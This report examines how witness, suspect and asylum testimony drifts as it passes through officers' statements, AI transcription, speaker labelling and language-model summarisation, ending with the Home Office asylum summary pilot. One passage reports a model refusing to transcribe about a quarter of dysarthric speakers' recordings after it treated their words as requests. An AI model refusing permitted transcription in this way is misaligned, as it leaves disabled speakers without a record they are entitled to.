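# How human testimony loses its source in chains of AI transcription, summarisation and drafting

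## Testimony, provenance and the written record before AI

Testimony is an account that a person gives of what they saw, did, felt or know, so that others can rely on it. A witness gives one to a police officer, an asylum seeker to an interviewer, a patient to a doctor, a parent to a social worker. Whoever later makes a decision based on that account usually reads it in a document, usually one written by someone other than the speaker. Until recently people wrote these documents themselves, but now software often does part of the work. Speech recognition turns a recording into text, and a language model (a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next) summarises that text or drafts the document from it.

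Human writers were changing people's accounts long before AI. How much they changed those accounts matters, because an AI draft with errors may still be better than what an officer would have written without AI.

### The terms and the chain

Suppose a woman on her doorstep tells a police officer, "I heard a door bang about ten, I think. My sister saw him leave." That is her testimony, or account. The officer's body camera footage is the *original record*, the earliest fixed form of the account. If the officer had worn no camera and had written up the conversation in the car, the note would be the original record, and her exact words would already be lost.

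*Provenance* is the traceable history of a statement: who said it, when, to whom, and what anyone has done to it since. In this example, the history might be that the woman spoke on Tuesday evening, software transcribed the footage that night, and the officer edited the text on Wednesday. *Attribution* is only the link between a statement and the person who made it. Here, the claim that the man left comes from the sister, who was not at the door.

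*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a text contains only what its source supports. "She thought she heard a door bang at about ten" is faithful to a recording in which she says so, even if the door really banged at eleven. An *omission* is source content that the text leaves out and that matters to its use. For example, leaving out "I think" can make a guess read as a fact. An *unsupported addition*, which AI researchers often call a hallucination, is content that the source does not contain. "She heard him slam the door" is an unsupported addition if she said only that she thought she heard a door bang, because it adds who caused the noise.

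The typical chain runs from speech to recording, transcript, summary, drafted document and decision. A woman speaks to an officer, whose questions already steer what she talks about. A camera records the sound once the officer has switched it on. Software or a typist transcribes the audio. A language model or a caseworker then summarises the transcript, often without going back to the audio, and a model or an official turns the summary into the document the institution needs, such as a police report or a clinical letter. Finally, somebody decides whether to charge a suspect, grant asylum or treat a patient. Each *step* works from the output of the one before. The difference that builds up between the current text and the original record is called *drift*, which Frederic Bartlett's retelling experiments made famous for human memory.

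People further along the chain see less of it. The officer was at the door, but the prosecutor may have only the last text. The woman may also see only that text, for the few minutes it takes to read and sign it. She may read it again much later. Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022), in *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, point out that witnesses may reread their statements before they testify, so an officer's mistake can end up in the witness's own memory.

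In traditional practice, one person carries out most of the chain. An officer who listens, asks questions and writes the statement by hand is transcribing, summarising and drafting at once, and leaves no intermediate text for anyone to inspect.

### Three losses

Testimony can go wrong in different ways as it is passed on, and these need different remedies. Sometimes the content changes, as when "about ten, I think" becomes "at 10 p.m." Sometimes the content survives but the record of who said it is lost. "The man left the house" may be true, but a reader who can no longer tell that it came from the sister, by way of the woman at the door, will not think of interviewing the sister. Sometimes the content and speaker are both preserved but nobody can check them, because no one made or kept a recording, or because the recording runs to three hours and the document doesn't indicate where to listen.

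Comparing the facts in the transcript and the statement will catch the altered time. Catching the omission of the sister also requires comparing who said what. Neither comparison is possible without a recording. A document that can't be checked may contain no errors, but its reader can't tell whether it does.

### How much officers changed

Measuring the human baseline requires both a recording of the interview and the written statement, and researchers have seldom had both. Milne and colleagues had 15 such pairs from two police forces in England and Wales. Officers had recorded their interviews with real witnesses and victims for a national evaluation of interview training in 2001, and the recordings included the officers writing out the statements by hand. Ten of the cases were thefts, three were criminal damage, one was an assault and one was a public order incident. Each witness had signed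 the statement as accurate. One coder coded every interview and statement detail by detail, and a second coder, who repeated this for four pairs, agreed with the first 99.3% of the time.

All 15 statements differed from the interviews behind them. Added together, the pairs contain 3,572 details, which divide as follows.

| What happened to the detail | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
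| Same in interview and statement | 2,365 | 66% | |
| Omitted from the statement | 520 | 15% | "I didn't actually see any damage" |
| Added by the officer | 252 | 7% | "There were no obstructions to my view" |
| Already known to the officer | 216 | 6% | The witness's address |
| Distorted | 209 | 6% | "Few of the lads" became "Gang of youths" |
| Contradicted | 10 | 0.3% | "Couldn't hear what was being said" became "I recall the conversation during this" |

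The additions look worse to a prosecutor, who has only the written statement. Of the 3,052 details the officers wrote down, 252 (about one in twelve) were additions, meaning that the witness had not said them and the coders did not count them as background the officer already knew. One long statement accounts for 105 of these, and without it the figure drops to about one in seventeen. The statements varied widely, with omissions ranging from under 1% of the details to 52%. The statement with the fewest omissions, two out of 343 details, also had the most distortions, 46, so an officer who left out very little did not necessarily record the rest accurately.

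Some of the additions have a plausible explanation. Police in England and Wales learn a checklist called ADVOKATE, which comes from a court ruling on eyewitness evidence and includes whether anything obstructed the witness's view. A well-trained officer would therefore expect a statement to contain a sentence like "There were no obstructions to my view". Milne and colleagues similarly suggest that officers write towards their idea of a good statement. They also suggest that officers may confuse their sources, remembering a detail such as "Brown hair" from another witness and attributing it to this one.

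Fifteen interviews from 2001 cannot establish a national error rate, and Milne and colleagues call the work exploratory. They argue that statement-taking has hardly changed since. The officers also knew they were being taped, which if anything should have made them more careful.

Statements were more accurate in a later experiment. Walsh, Areh and colleagues (2022), in *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements*, showed mock witnesses a video of a crime lasting about two and a half minutes. Within two hours, a serving investigator from a small UK agency interviewed each witness and wrote a statement. Measured against what the witnesses had said in the 30 interviews, with omissions counted as errors, the statements were 86.8% accurate on average, ranging from 52% to 100%. Only one matched its interview completely. On a roughly similar count, the 2001 statements were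 about 70% accurate. But the investigators in the experiment had a short, simple event to record and had received half a day of refresher training the week before.

Walsh and colleagues also checked the witnesses' spoken accounts against the video and found them 87.7% accurate. Adding the officers' own errors lowered accuracy to 77%, although each step's errors looked tolerable separately. Investigators' years of service bore no relation to the accuracy of the statement, but interviewing skill did help. Combined accuracy was 82% for investigators whose interviewing the researchers rated acceptable or better, and 65% for the rest.

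Older studies summarised by Milne and colleagues also found that written accounts omit information from interviews, though the amounts vary widely. In a 1994 experiment by Köhnken and colleagues, statements that interviewers wrote immediately after a mock interview contained about two thirds of what the witness had reported. In a study by Hyman Gregory and colleagues (2011), reports that 13 American investigators wrote after a mock interview omitted 68% of the witness's information, and 40% of the missing material was relevant to the crime. Lamb and colleagues (2000) examined 20 real interviews with children and found that supposedly verbatim notes omitted a quarter of the forensically relevant details. The Independent reported that Inspector Maxwell McLean of the West Yorkshire police had compared tapes of 16 witness interviews from 1992 with the officers' statements. None of the statements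 contained all the relevant information the witness had given, although every witness had signed. McLean wanted the Home Office to make tape recording compulsory for witnesses, as it already was for suspects under caution.

There is no single human error rate to compare an AI system with. Omission rates alone range from 15% to 68% in these studies, depending on whether the event was real, how long the officer waited before writing, and whether the researchers counted every detail or only the relevant ones. A claim that software does better or worse than an officer means little without details of the officer and the task.

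### Whose words they were

Linguists noticed early that much of the wording and structure of a statement comes from the police. Counting details misses this influence. In 1992 two barristers, Heaton-Armstrong and Wolchover, complained of a "fiction" that statements are mostly "the product of straight dictation", when officers obtain the narrative by asking questions and then leave the questions out.

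In Sweden, Jönsson's *On being heard in court trials and police interrogations* (1988) used tapes of 30 police interrogations of people suspected of minor theft and fraud. The written reports could pass for the suspects' own stories, but a considerable part of the information in them came from the police. Jönsson and Linell's *Story generations* (1991) compared interrogations about fraud, theft and shoplifting with the resulting reports. According to the summary in Ask and Lindh's *Språk och rätt i forskning, utbildning och praktik* (2025), the officers compressed the talk, and the text became denser and more complex than anything the suspect had said. In the Netherlands, van Charldorp's *What happened?* examined 11 interrogations and found that the written story was more factual, precise and intentional than the spoken one. Presenting an act as more intentional matters for a suspect because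 criminal liability often depends on intent.

The most recent study of this kind, the Norwegian *Who said what?* (Diepeveen, 2025), compared recordings of suspect interviews with the official reports and found a clear tendency to underreport the part police had played in shaping and rephrasing the story. Many sentences were ambiguous about whether the wording was the suspect's or the officer's, and the voice could shift from one to the other without any indication. Suspects can comment on the text, but according to *Public defence*, the University of South-Eastern Norway's summary of Diepeveen's doctoral thesis, the investigator decides what is relevant enough to include and which of the suspect's objections count. Human report writers can therefore obscure who said what even when every fact they record is correct.

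Komter's *Practical narratives in the criminal law process* follows the suspect's statement from the police interview into the case file and on to the courtroom, where lawyers quote from it. By then the statement has acquired "a thick layer of legal varnish". Komter attributes this partly to the officer writing with future readers in mind and partly to the practical circumstances of the job, neither of which requires bad faith.

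### Chain of custody and archival provenance

Giannelli (1983), in *Chain of Custody and Identification of Real Evidence*, explains that whoever offers an object in evidence must show that it is the same object that was at the scene and that its condition is "substantially unchanged". If the object is unmistakable, such as a gun with a serial number, a witness can identify it. Otherwise, or if the case depends on the object's condition or on a laboratory test, the party needs a chain of custody, which is a record of each person who physically held the object, in order, and what they did with it. The UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence*, a guide to North Carolina law updated in 2024, makes much the same distinction.

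Chain-of-custody records work well for a recording but badly for a summary of it, because a summary is supposed to differ from its source and so cannot be called substantially unchanged. A flawless log can show that one officer held the file from Tuesday until the trial, even if the summary in that file describes a witness's "few of the lads" as a gang. Rules on hearsay and on a witness's "own words" deal more directly with the wording.

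One part of custody law applies fairly well to records of testimony. Giannelli notes that the chain of custody for a suspected drug need only run as far as the chemist's analysis, since the chemist can testify to the result even if the sample later disappears. But some American courts had begun to recognise a defendant's right to retest. In 1980 the Colorado Supreme Court upheld the suppression of evidence about a defendant's severed fingertip because the police had failed to preserve it for re-examination. A recording is to a written statement roughly what the sample is to the laboratory report. As long as the recording or sample exists, someone who doubts the result can repeat the work that produced it.

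Archivists mean something else by provenance. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists traces the idea to the French principle of *respect des fonds*, under which an archive keeps one creator's records together and separate from everyone else's. In 1881 the Prussian State Archives tightened the principle by requiring archivists to group records by the administrative unit that had created them and keep them in the order in which that unit had registered them. The InterPARES Trust glossary entry for *provenance* includes a broader definition that covers everyone who created, kept or used a record. These practices protect context that historians depend on, but they track the finished record, and the creator of a witness statement, in this sense, is the police force. An archivist could file the doorstep statement under the right force, in the right order, with every later transfer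 noted, and the catalogue would still not show that it was the sister who saw the man leave.

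## Turning speech into text

The first step after recording the woman on the doorstep is usually transcription, which courts tend to treat as an administrative matter. But a modern speech recogniser works partly like a language model, so it can write fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

### How a recogniser works

Much of the research concerns Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, outline its design. The program first converts the audio into a log-Mel spectrogram, a kind of picture that shows how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch at each moment. A neural network called the encoder turns that picture into a long series of numbers representing the speech. A second network, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point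 it estimates

P(next token | audio, text so far)

for every token it could write, and the program normally takes the likeliest.

The text so far helps the decoder greatly with unclear speech. After "My sister saw him", a blurred sound is much more likely to be "leave" than "leaf". But the decoder can also continue the text when the audio gives no useful information. During a silence, or while a lorry passes, it still calculates a probability for each possible next token, and it produces words unless the most likely option is to stop.

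Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, describe this as a failure of grounding, in which the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript. They found that in two other recognisers, skipping the encoder's final block changed the output for nearly every utterance, while skipping the middle blocks had little effect. They present this as a precondition for invented text rather than a full explanation of it. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that activity inside Whisper's decoder clearly separates speech from non-speech, yet the model writes confident text for both. The decoder therefore contains the information needed to leave a blank, but the program doesn't use it.

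How often Whisper writes text for recordings without speech depends heavily on the clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3% of them. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), every OpenAI version of Whisper tested wrote words for all 4,421 speechless clips, while a retrained version did so for 8.5%. More than half of large-v3's outputs were stock phrases from a known list. A filter can safely delete those phrases only if the clip is already known to contain no speech, because witnesses also say things like "thank you".

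Some newer models that take in audio directly do better. *MECAT* (2025) includes two silent clips. A small Qwen model reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one of them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either. Two clips are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest that the problem is fixable.

### Counting the errors

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate, or WER. They line it up with a careful human transcript and count the words that the software replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or put in (insertions):

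WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a witness says, "I did not see him leave by the back door." If the software drops "the" from this ten-word sentence, the word error rate (WER) is 10%, and the transcript is slightly clumsy but keeps its meaning. If it drops "not" instead, the WER is still 10%, but the transcript reads "I did see him leave by the back door", which reverses the testimony.

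In medicine, too, a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another, as Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER*, which proposes scoring medical terms separately. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) tested speech recognisers for meetings of breast cancer teams. On an augmented set of recordings, Whisper large-v3 and Amazon's medical transcription service recovered only 56% and 59% of the clinical phrases. A lower word error rate (WER) did not consistently mean that more clinical terms were recovered. *Beyond WER* (2026) found that background noise could increase safety-relevant errors in AI-written clinical notes even when the transcript seemed to change only modestly.

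The score also depends on how researchers standardise the text before comparing it. "Ten four" and "10-4" are the same police code, but a strict comparison counts the difference as errors. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without this step for police radio in Baltimore. On the same recordings, Whisper large-v3 has a WER of 60% before standardisation and 37% after.

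WER can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words as errors. If a recogniser outputs twelve words for a two-word answer, it has made at least ten errors, so the WER is at least 500%.

### Invented sentences

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues made the best-known measurement of invented text in *Careless Whisper* (2024). They used nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive that covers both people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April transcript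 added softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and its May transcript added sticks dipped in egg wash.

Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 187 segments (1.4%). Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful. Some contained violence, such as a "blood-soaked stroller" added to a story about rescuing a cat. Others had phrases from online video, like "Thank you for watching!" Made-up names, relatives and illnesses appeared in 13% of the affected transcripts. These seem the most dangerous for testimony, because readers expect a witness or patient to mention such details.

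Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of an aphasic speaker's segment contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Segments with a larger share of non-vocal time were more likely to contain invented text, even after adjusting for other characteristics. A witness who keeps stopping because she is upset might face the same risk, although the study did not test that.

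These figures describe Whisper in spring 2023 and are probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs. But when Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 bad segments that December, only 12 still produced inventions. They found none when systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI transcribed the same segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

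That conclusion has not held up. Whisper had failed on all 187 segments, so they were a poor place to look for other systems' failures. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers, three of them from Nvidia, on recordings of companies' earnings calls. They picked 3,611 clips on which the systems disagreed most, and paid annotators to compare every transcript with the audio. All seven systems invented text, at rates ranging from 21% to 44% of the clips. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the clips were deliberately hard, but they show that the fault is not limited to one company's systems or to silent stretches of audio.

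The most common invented words and phrases in *HALAS* were short, among them "you", "thank you", "okay" and "yes". An extra "yes" rarely matters in an earnings call, but straight after a question in a police interview it reads as an answer.

Such inventions are still hard to catch automatically, and they occurred even in a transcript with a WER of about 6%. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper large-v3 caught 59% of the affected clips, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Chaparala and colleagues found that the recognisers' confidence scores did not separate good police-radio transcripts from bad ones. An agency that sends only "low-confidence" passages to a human checker could therefore miss many of the worst errors.

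### Who was speaking

A transcript of a conversation also needs speaker labels. *Diarisation* is the automatic division of a recording by speaker. A typical system finds the stretches that contain speech, computes a numerical description of the voice in each, and groups the stretches that sound alike. The labels are usually "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", so someone still has to work out which one is the officer.

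*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for body-camera audio that runs diarisation and transcription separately, then gives each word to the speaker whose segment overlaps it most in time. The two branches were kept apart because aggressive noise removal helped with speaker labels but could damage the transcription. The overlap rule is sensible for most words, but if a woman says "no" while an officer is still finishing his question, the system may put her answer in his line.

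The standard measure is the diarisation error rate, or DER. As *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) defines it,

DER = (false speech + missed speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech

with everything measured in time. Take an interview with 600 seconds of speech. If the software labels 12 seconds of noise as speech, misses 30 seconds and gives 24 seconds to the wrong person, the DER is 66/600, or 11%. A half-second "yes" in the wrong mouth would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

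The best diarization systems, which label who spoke when, have error rates of about 11% on recent benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested five systems on 196.6 hours of audio, and the best had an error rate of 11.2%. Missed speech caused most of the error, followed by confusion between speakers. In *MS-Bench*, He, Zi and colleagues (2026) got almost the same best result, 10.96%, on a different and deliberately varied set of recordings.

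Overlapping speech is much harder to transcribe. He and colleagues compared uninterrupted utterances with utterances from the same recordings that other voices covered for at least half their length. Across seven systems, heavy overlap raised the word error rate by 27 to 39 percentage points and the share of utterances assigned to the wrong speaker by 4 to 19 points. The systems detected 71–93% of the overlapped speech but assigned only 31–63% of it to the right person. Similar voices caused confusion even without overlap, which could matter if the sister joins the conversation at the door.

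*AI vs. human transcription* found similar results in real police recordings. It compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 body-camera videos, about 23 hours of footage. The AI transcripts captured much of the wording but were noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially when several people were involved. The transcript's speaker labels, including any errors, carry over into every later document that relies on it.

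### Whose words come out worst

A body camera sits on the officer's chest, so it records the officer most clearly. In *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, Field, Verma and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects the transcription of traffic stops. They adapted Whisper using transcripts from hundreds of stops, then tested it on 20 others. The word error rate was 12–13% for officers and 44–49% for members of the public. Drivers were further from the microphone and spoke in short bursts, and even human transcribers often marked their words as unintelligible.

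One driver said something indistinct that ended in "expired like la– December". The unadapted Whisper transcribed this as "The fire started in December." Field and colleagues warn that the adapted model's made-up text was particularly hard to spot without the audio, because it tended to be plausible for a traffic stop.

The test was small, and these are not the newest models, but police audio remains difficult. Chaparala and colleagues measured word error rates of 34–44% for Whisper large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR on police radio in Baltimore and Chicago, even after standardising the text. In one clip, the call sign "charlie 22" became "are they playing too". *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that such errors were systematic, with Whisper regularly missing the numbers and code words that police use most. Radio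 is noisier than an interview room, so transcripts of recorded interviews should be considerably more accurate.

Accent affects accuracy even when the recording is clean. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. They compared each set's standard accent, American or southern British, with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Some new systems did as much as 65 points worse than their predecessors on a minority accent, while remaining reliable on mainstream American English. Developers might not notice, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered accent diversity.

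Older results show gaps at least as large for race and dialect. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), an earlier study led by Koenecke found average WERs of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems. Whisper Large had a WER of 89% on Jamaican Patois, while a smaller Whisper model trained on Patois recordings had a WER of 30%. The gap therefore depends partly on which recordings developers collect. Field and colleagues found no significant racial difference in the 20 traffic stops they studied, but that sample may be too small to reveal one.

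A transcript with a low error rate can still contain serious mistakes that are hard to spot. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, ran a recent version of Whisper on interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who spoke Panjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors replaced one word with another. Of those replacements, 32.4% changed the meaning considerably but still made sense in context, which is roughly one in every fifty words spoken. A police transcriber reading the text would have little reason to question them.

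A model can also refuse to transcribe a disabled speaker. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested general models on dysarthric speech, in which poor muscle control makes words unclear. When the researchers added clinical information to the instructions, one model, Gemma-4-12B, refused to transcribe in about 24% of cases, up from 2.4%. It treated the recorded words as a request to itself, so it might refuse to transcribe an account that includes "call the police".

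### Interpreted and translated accounts

If the speaker and the officer don't share a language, the testimony must also be translated. Software may transcribe the speech in its original language and then translate the transcript, including any mistakes in it. Or it may turn the speech directly into English, which may leave no transcript in the speaker's own language to check. An officer who reads only the English cannot tell whether a strange answer came from the speaker or from a bad translation.

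Police already use such tools. Stuart Cameron, chief of police in Old Westbury, New York, told A&E Crime + Investigation that live translation through body cameras was especially useful because even a couple of minutes can make a difference in an active situation. That is a good reason to use it at the roadside, but a weaker reason to rely on the English text months later. Published error rates for machine-translated police or asylum interviews are hard to find.

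Whisper can also produce text in the wrong language. When Koenecke and colleagues set it to English, it still returned some passages in other languages. A Ukrainian passage accurately recorded what the speaker had said, but a Chinese one was made up, repeated itself and ended by thanking people for watching.

### What a correct transcript leaves out

Suppose an officer asks a woman, "Did he threaten you?" She looks back into the house, waits four seconds and says, very quietly, "No." Even if the software gets every word right, the transcript has only the question and the "No", without the look, the pause or the quiet voice.

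Timestamps can preserve pauses if someone keeps them, but glances and gestures survive only on video. Without the gesture, "He hit me here" doesn't tell the reader where the blow landed. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) notes that tone and intonation carry meaning and emotion, and that filtering out background noise can remove some of this from the audio. Hesitations are often removed deliberately. In *MedASR* (2026), a test of medical dictation, the researchers removed fillers such as "uh" and words marked unintelligible before calculating the word error rate. That makes sense for a doctor dictating a letter, but a witness's "uh" before a name may be the only sign of doubt, and under this scoring a system can delete it without affecting its score.

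### The case for automation

Most recordings would have no transcript if software didn't produce one. Field and colleagues note that most body-camera footage goes unreviewed unless there is a lawsuit or a high-profile incident. Human transcription is slow and expensive, and three years of Baltimore police radio alone come to more than 91 million files.

Searching that material can help the public as well as the police. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* describes models that distinguished lower-level encounters in New York from stops that legally require reasonable suspicion, with 72–91% accuracy. Oversight teams could use them to decide which footage to watch first. Molloy and colleagues also found a use for poor transcripts. They corrected the software's word counts with a small human-transcribed sample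 and got statistically reliable estimates for 56% of police keywords, compared with 43% from software alone and 27% from the human sample alone. This works for counting words across thousands of recordings, where errors can be estimated and subtracted, but it can't restore a "not" missing from one witness's transcript.

Speech recognition software may already be good enough for routine drafts in quieter settings. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) tested speech recognition models on German medical history-taking and concluded that current models performed excellently before any adaptation and could already support automated record-keeping.

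Human transcripts contain errors too. The annotators for *HALAS* frequently found mistakes in the reference transcripts that came with the earnings calls, and the final reviewer marked 14% of the examples inaudible. Field and colleagues found human transcripts of traffic stops that attributed speech to the wrong person. In a police station, the alternative to an automatic transcript would often be an officer's written statement rather than a professional transcript, and in the English and Welsh interviews from 2001 those statements left out 15% of the details. An automatic transcript of a clear, two-person interview could well preserve more of the account than such a statement, provided the recording stays with the transcript.

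## Summarising a single transcript

The transcript of a UK asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, now gives its caseworkers summaries of these transcripts written by a language model, using a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS). The ministry published a short evaluation of its pilot, and campaigners and MPs have since obtained more details through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests.

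### How a model writes a summary

A language model normally summarises a transcript by writing new sentences rather than picking out existing ones. The program gives the model a *prompt*, a set of written instructions, followed by the transcript. The model then writes the summary one token at a time, much as a speech recogniser does, but from the instructions and the transcript instead of audio. No separate stage compares a finished sentence with the passage it is based on, so false sentences can be as fluent as true ones. The Home Office describes ACS as extracting and summarising information, which could suggest copying. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion for the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, stresses that ACS generates new text.

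The prompt largely determines what the summary emphasises. If the model is told to summarise the reasons a claimant fears going home, the summary will probably concentrate on arrests and threats. If the prompt includes a template with headings for family, travel and reasons for leaving, the journey may get as much space as the arrests. A template can also lead the model to write something under a heading even if the claimant never talked about that subject. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that the Home Office refused a freedom of information request for its prompt. Outsiders therefore can't check which facts the model is told to include.

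A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a transcript exceeds the limit, the program splits it, has the model summarise each part, and merges the results. Suppose a claimant gives a date in answer to question 12 and corrects it at question 140. If the two answers fall in different parts, the summary of the first part will contain the wrong date without the correction. The merged summary may then keep the wrong date or present both dates as if she had changed her story.

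Splitting the transcript is probably unnecessary for most asylum interviews. According to the Open Rights Group, ACS uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts about 128,000 tokens, far more than a 50-page transcript contains. But a model can still neglect parts of a text that fits. The legal opinion cites a 2024 paper by Wan and colleagues on models that focused too much on the beginning and end of long texts and struggled with the middle. It also cites research in which models had trouble with subtext and ambiguous wording. A claimant who can't bring herself to say what the soldiers did to her may only imply it.

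### Four kinds of error

Suppose a claimant says: "In March soldiers took my brother. I was at my aunt's. In May two men came to my door and asked for me by name. I left a week later." A summary of this answer could go wrong in at least four ways.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "She was at home when soldiers took her brother." | She was at her aunt's |
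| Unsupported addition | "Two men came to her door and threatened her." | She mentioned no threat |
| Omission | "Two men visited her home in May." | They asked for her by name |
| False joining | "The soldiers who took her brother came for her in May." | She didn't say they were the same men |

False joining is easy to miss because the separate facts are all in the transcript. A checker who looks for the soldiers, the brother and the visit in May will find all three. This error makes her claim look stronger, so summarisation errors don't all work against the claimant.

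The contradiction is small, but if her written statement places her at her aunt's house, a caseworker who reads the summary may think she has changed her account.

The omission matters because caseworkers must consider all the material facts and decide whether the claimant would face a reasonable likelihood of persecution if she returned. Men asking for her by name would be evidence that somebody is looking for her, but without that detail their visit could have been for any reason.

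### Scoring a summary

Two different measurements are useful here:

faithfulness = statements the transcript supports / all statements in the summary

coverage = important facts in the summary / all important facts in the transcript

A summary consisting only of "Soldiers took her brother in March" is 100% faithful, but it leaves out almost the whole claim. A reviewer can measure faithfulness by checking each statement by hand or with an entailment check, in which a second model judges whether the statement follows from the transcript. Measuring coverage takes more work, because someone first has to read the whole transcript and list the facts that matter.

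The error rate also depends heavily on whether reviewers count faulty statements or faulty summaries. Suppose 99% of a model's statements are correct, errors occur at random, and each summary has 20 statements. The chance that a claimant's summary contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Human writers also do badly when errors are counted by document, since every police statement from the 2001 recordings differed from its interview. An error rate for whole AI summaries can't be compared directly with an error rate for details in a handwritten statement.

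### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in two decision-making units, the offices where caseworkers interview claimants and decide their claims. It chose these units because they were available. In the first phase, in May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second phase, in September and October, 45 used the summaries and 15 worked without them. The group using the summaries logged 334 cases, and the comparison group logged 95.

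On average, the test group spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office doesn't explain in the published evaluation how it assigned people or cases to the groups. Differences between the groups in caseworkers' experience or transcript length could account for some of the time saved.

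Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases continued in the usual way. The Home Office hasn't published the total number of summaries or a breakdown of the faults into inventions, contradictions and omissions. The Open Rights Group also objects that nobody outside the department can tell whether the faulty summaries were concentrated among particular nationalities, languages or complicated cases.

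The pilot can't show whether the model summarised better or worse than a person would have, because its comparison group had no summaries and the Home Office did not ask caseworkers to summarise the same interviews.

ACS gave no references to the transcript. A caseworker who doubted the sentence about two men visiting in May would have had no question number or page to look up. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simpler, and the Home Office wrote that it could revisit the choice later. Some of the users it interviewed said the lack of references meant they saved very little time. In the survey, 77% of respondents said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information.

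Critics and ministers have both repeated another survey result, that 23% of users were "not fully confident" in the summaries. That is almost certainly six people. The Home Office received 26 replies from the 60 caseworkers in the first phase, and excluded the six replies from the second phase because there were so few. It doesn't say how many replies the 23% is based on, but six out of 26 is 23%, and the other percentages match 11, 17 and 20 people out of 26.

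Six people are too few to establish how widespread distrust was, and the 34 caseworkers who didn't reply may have felt differently. Those who did reply had seen only the summaries that passed the specialists' check, so their doubts were about the tool's better summaries.

### Whether the summaries affected decisions

The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor worsened the quality of decisions. It checked a selection of cases from each group. Reviewers "sustained" a similar proportion of decisions in each group and attributed none of the failures to the tool.

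But the caseworkers never received the 9% of summaries that the specialists had rejected. The pilot therefore tested the software together with specialists who removed its worst summaries. It produced no evidence about how caseworkers handle a summary that omits or invents an arrest, which is the main risk if nobody checks the summaries first.

The Home Office also hasn't published the size of the dip sample. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and about half of the decisions had passed, chance could easily have produced a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups. A dip sample would be even less sensitive, so "no effect" means only that the check found no large effect.

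The reviewers recorded their assessments in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the UK's borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), describes the system's scale, which runs from QS1 to QS5. Decisions with only minor errors score QS1 or QS2 and count as satisfactory. A decision with even one significant error scores QS3. A decision with a "fail" error scores QS4 if the outcome is probably correct. It scores QS5 if the outcome is probably wrong or if the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding.

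Only 51% of the decisions sampled in the core adult units between April 2024 and March 2025, a period that includes the pilot, were satisfactory. With so many errors already, a few more from bad summaries would be hard to detect. The scores are also uncertain. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the figures.

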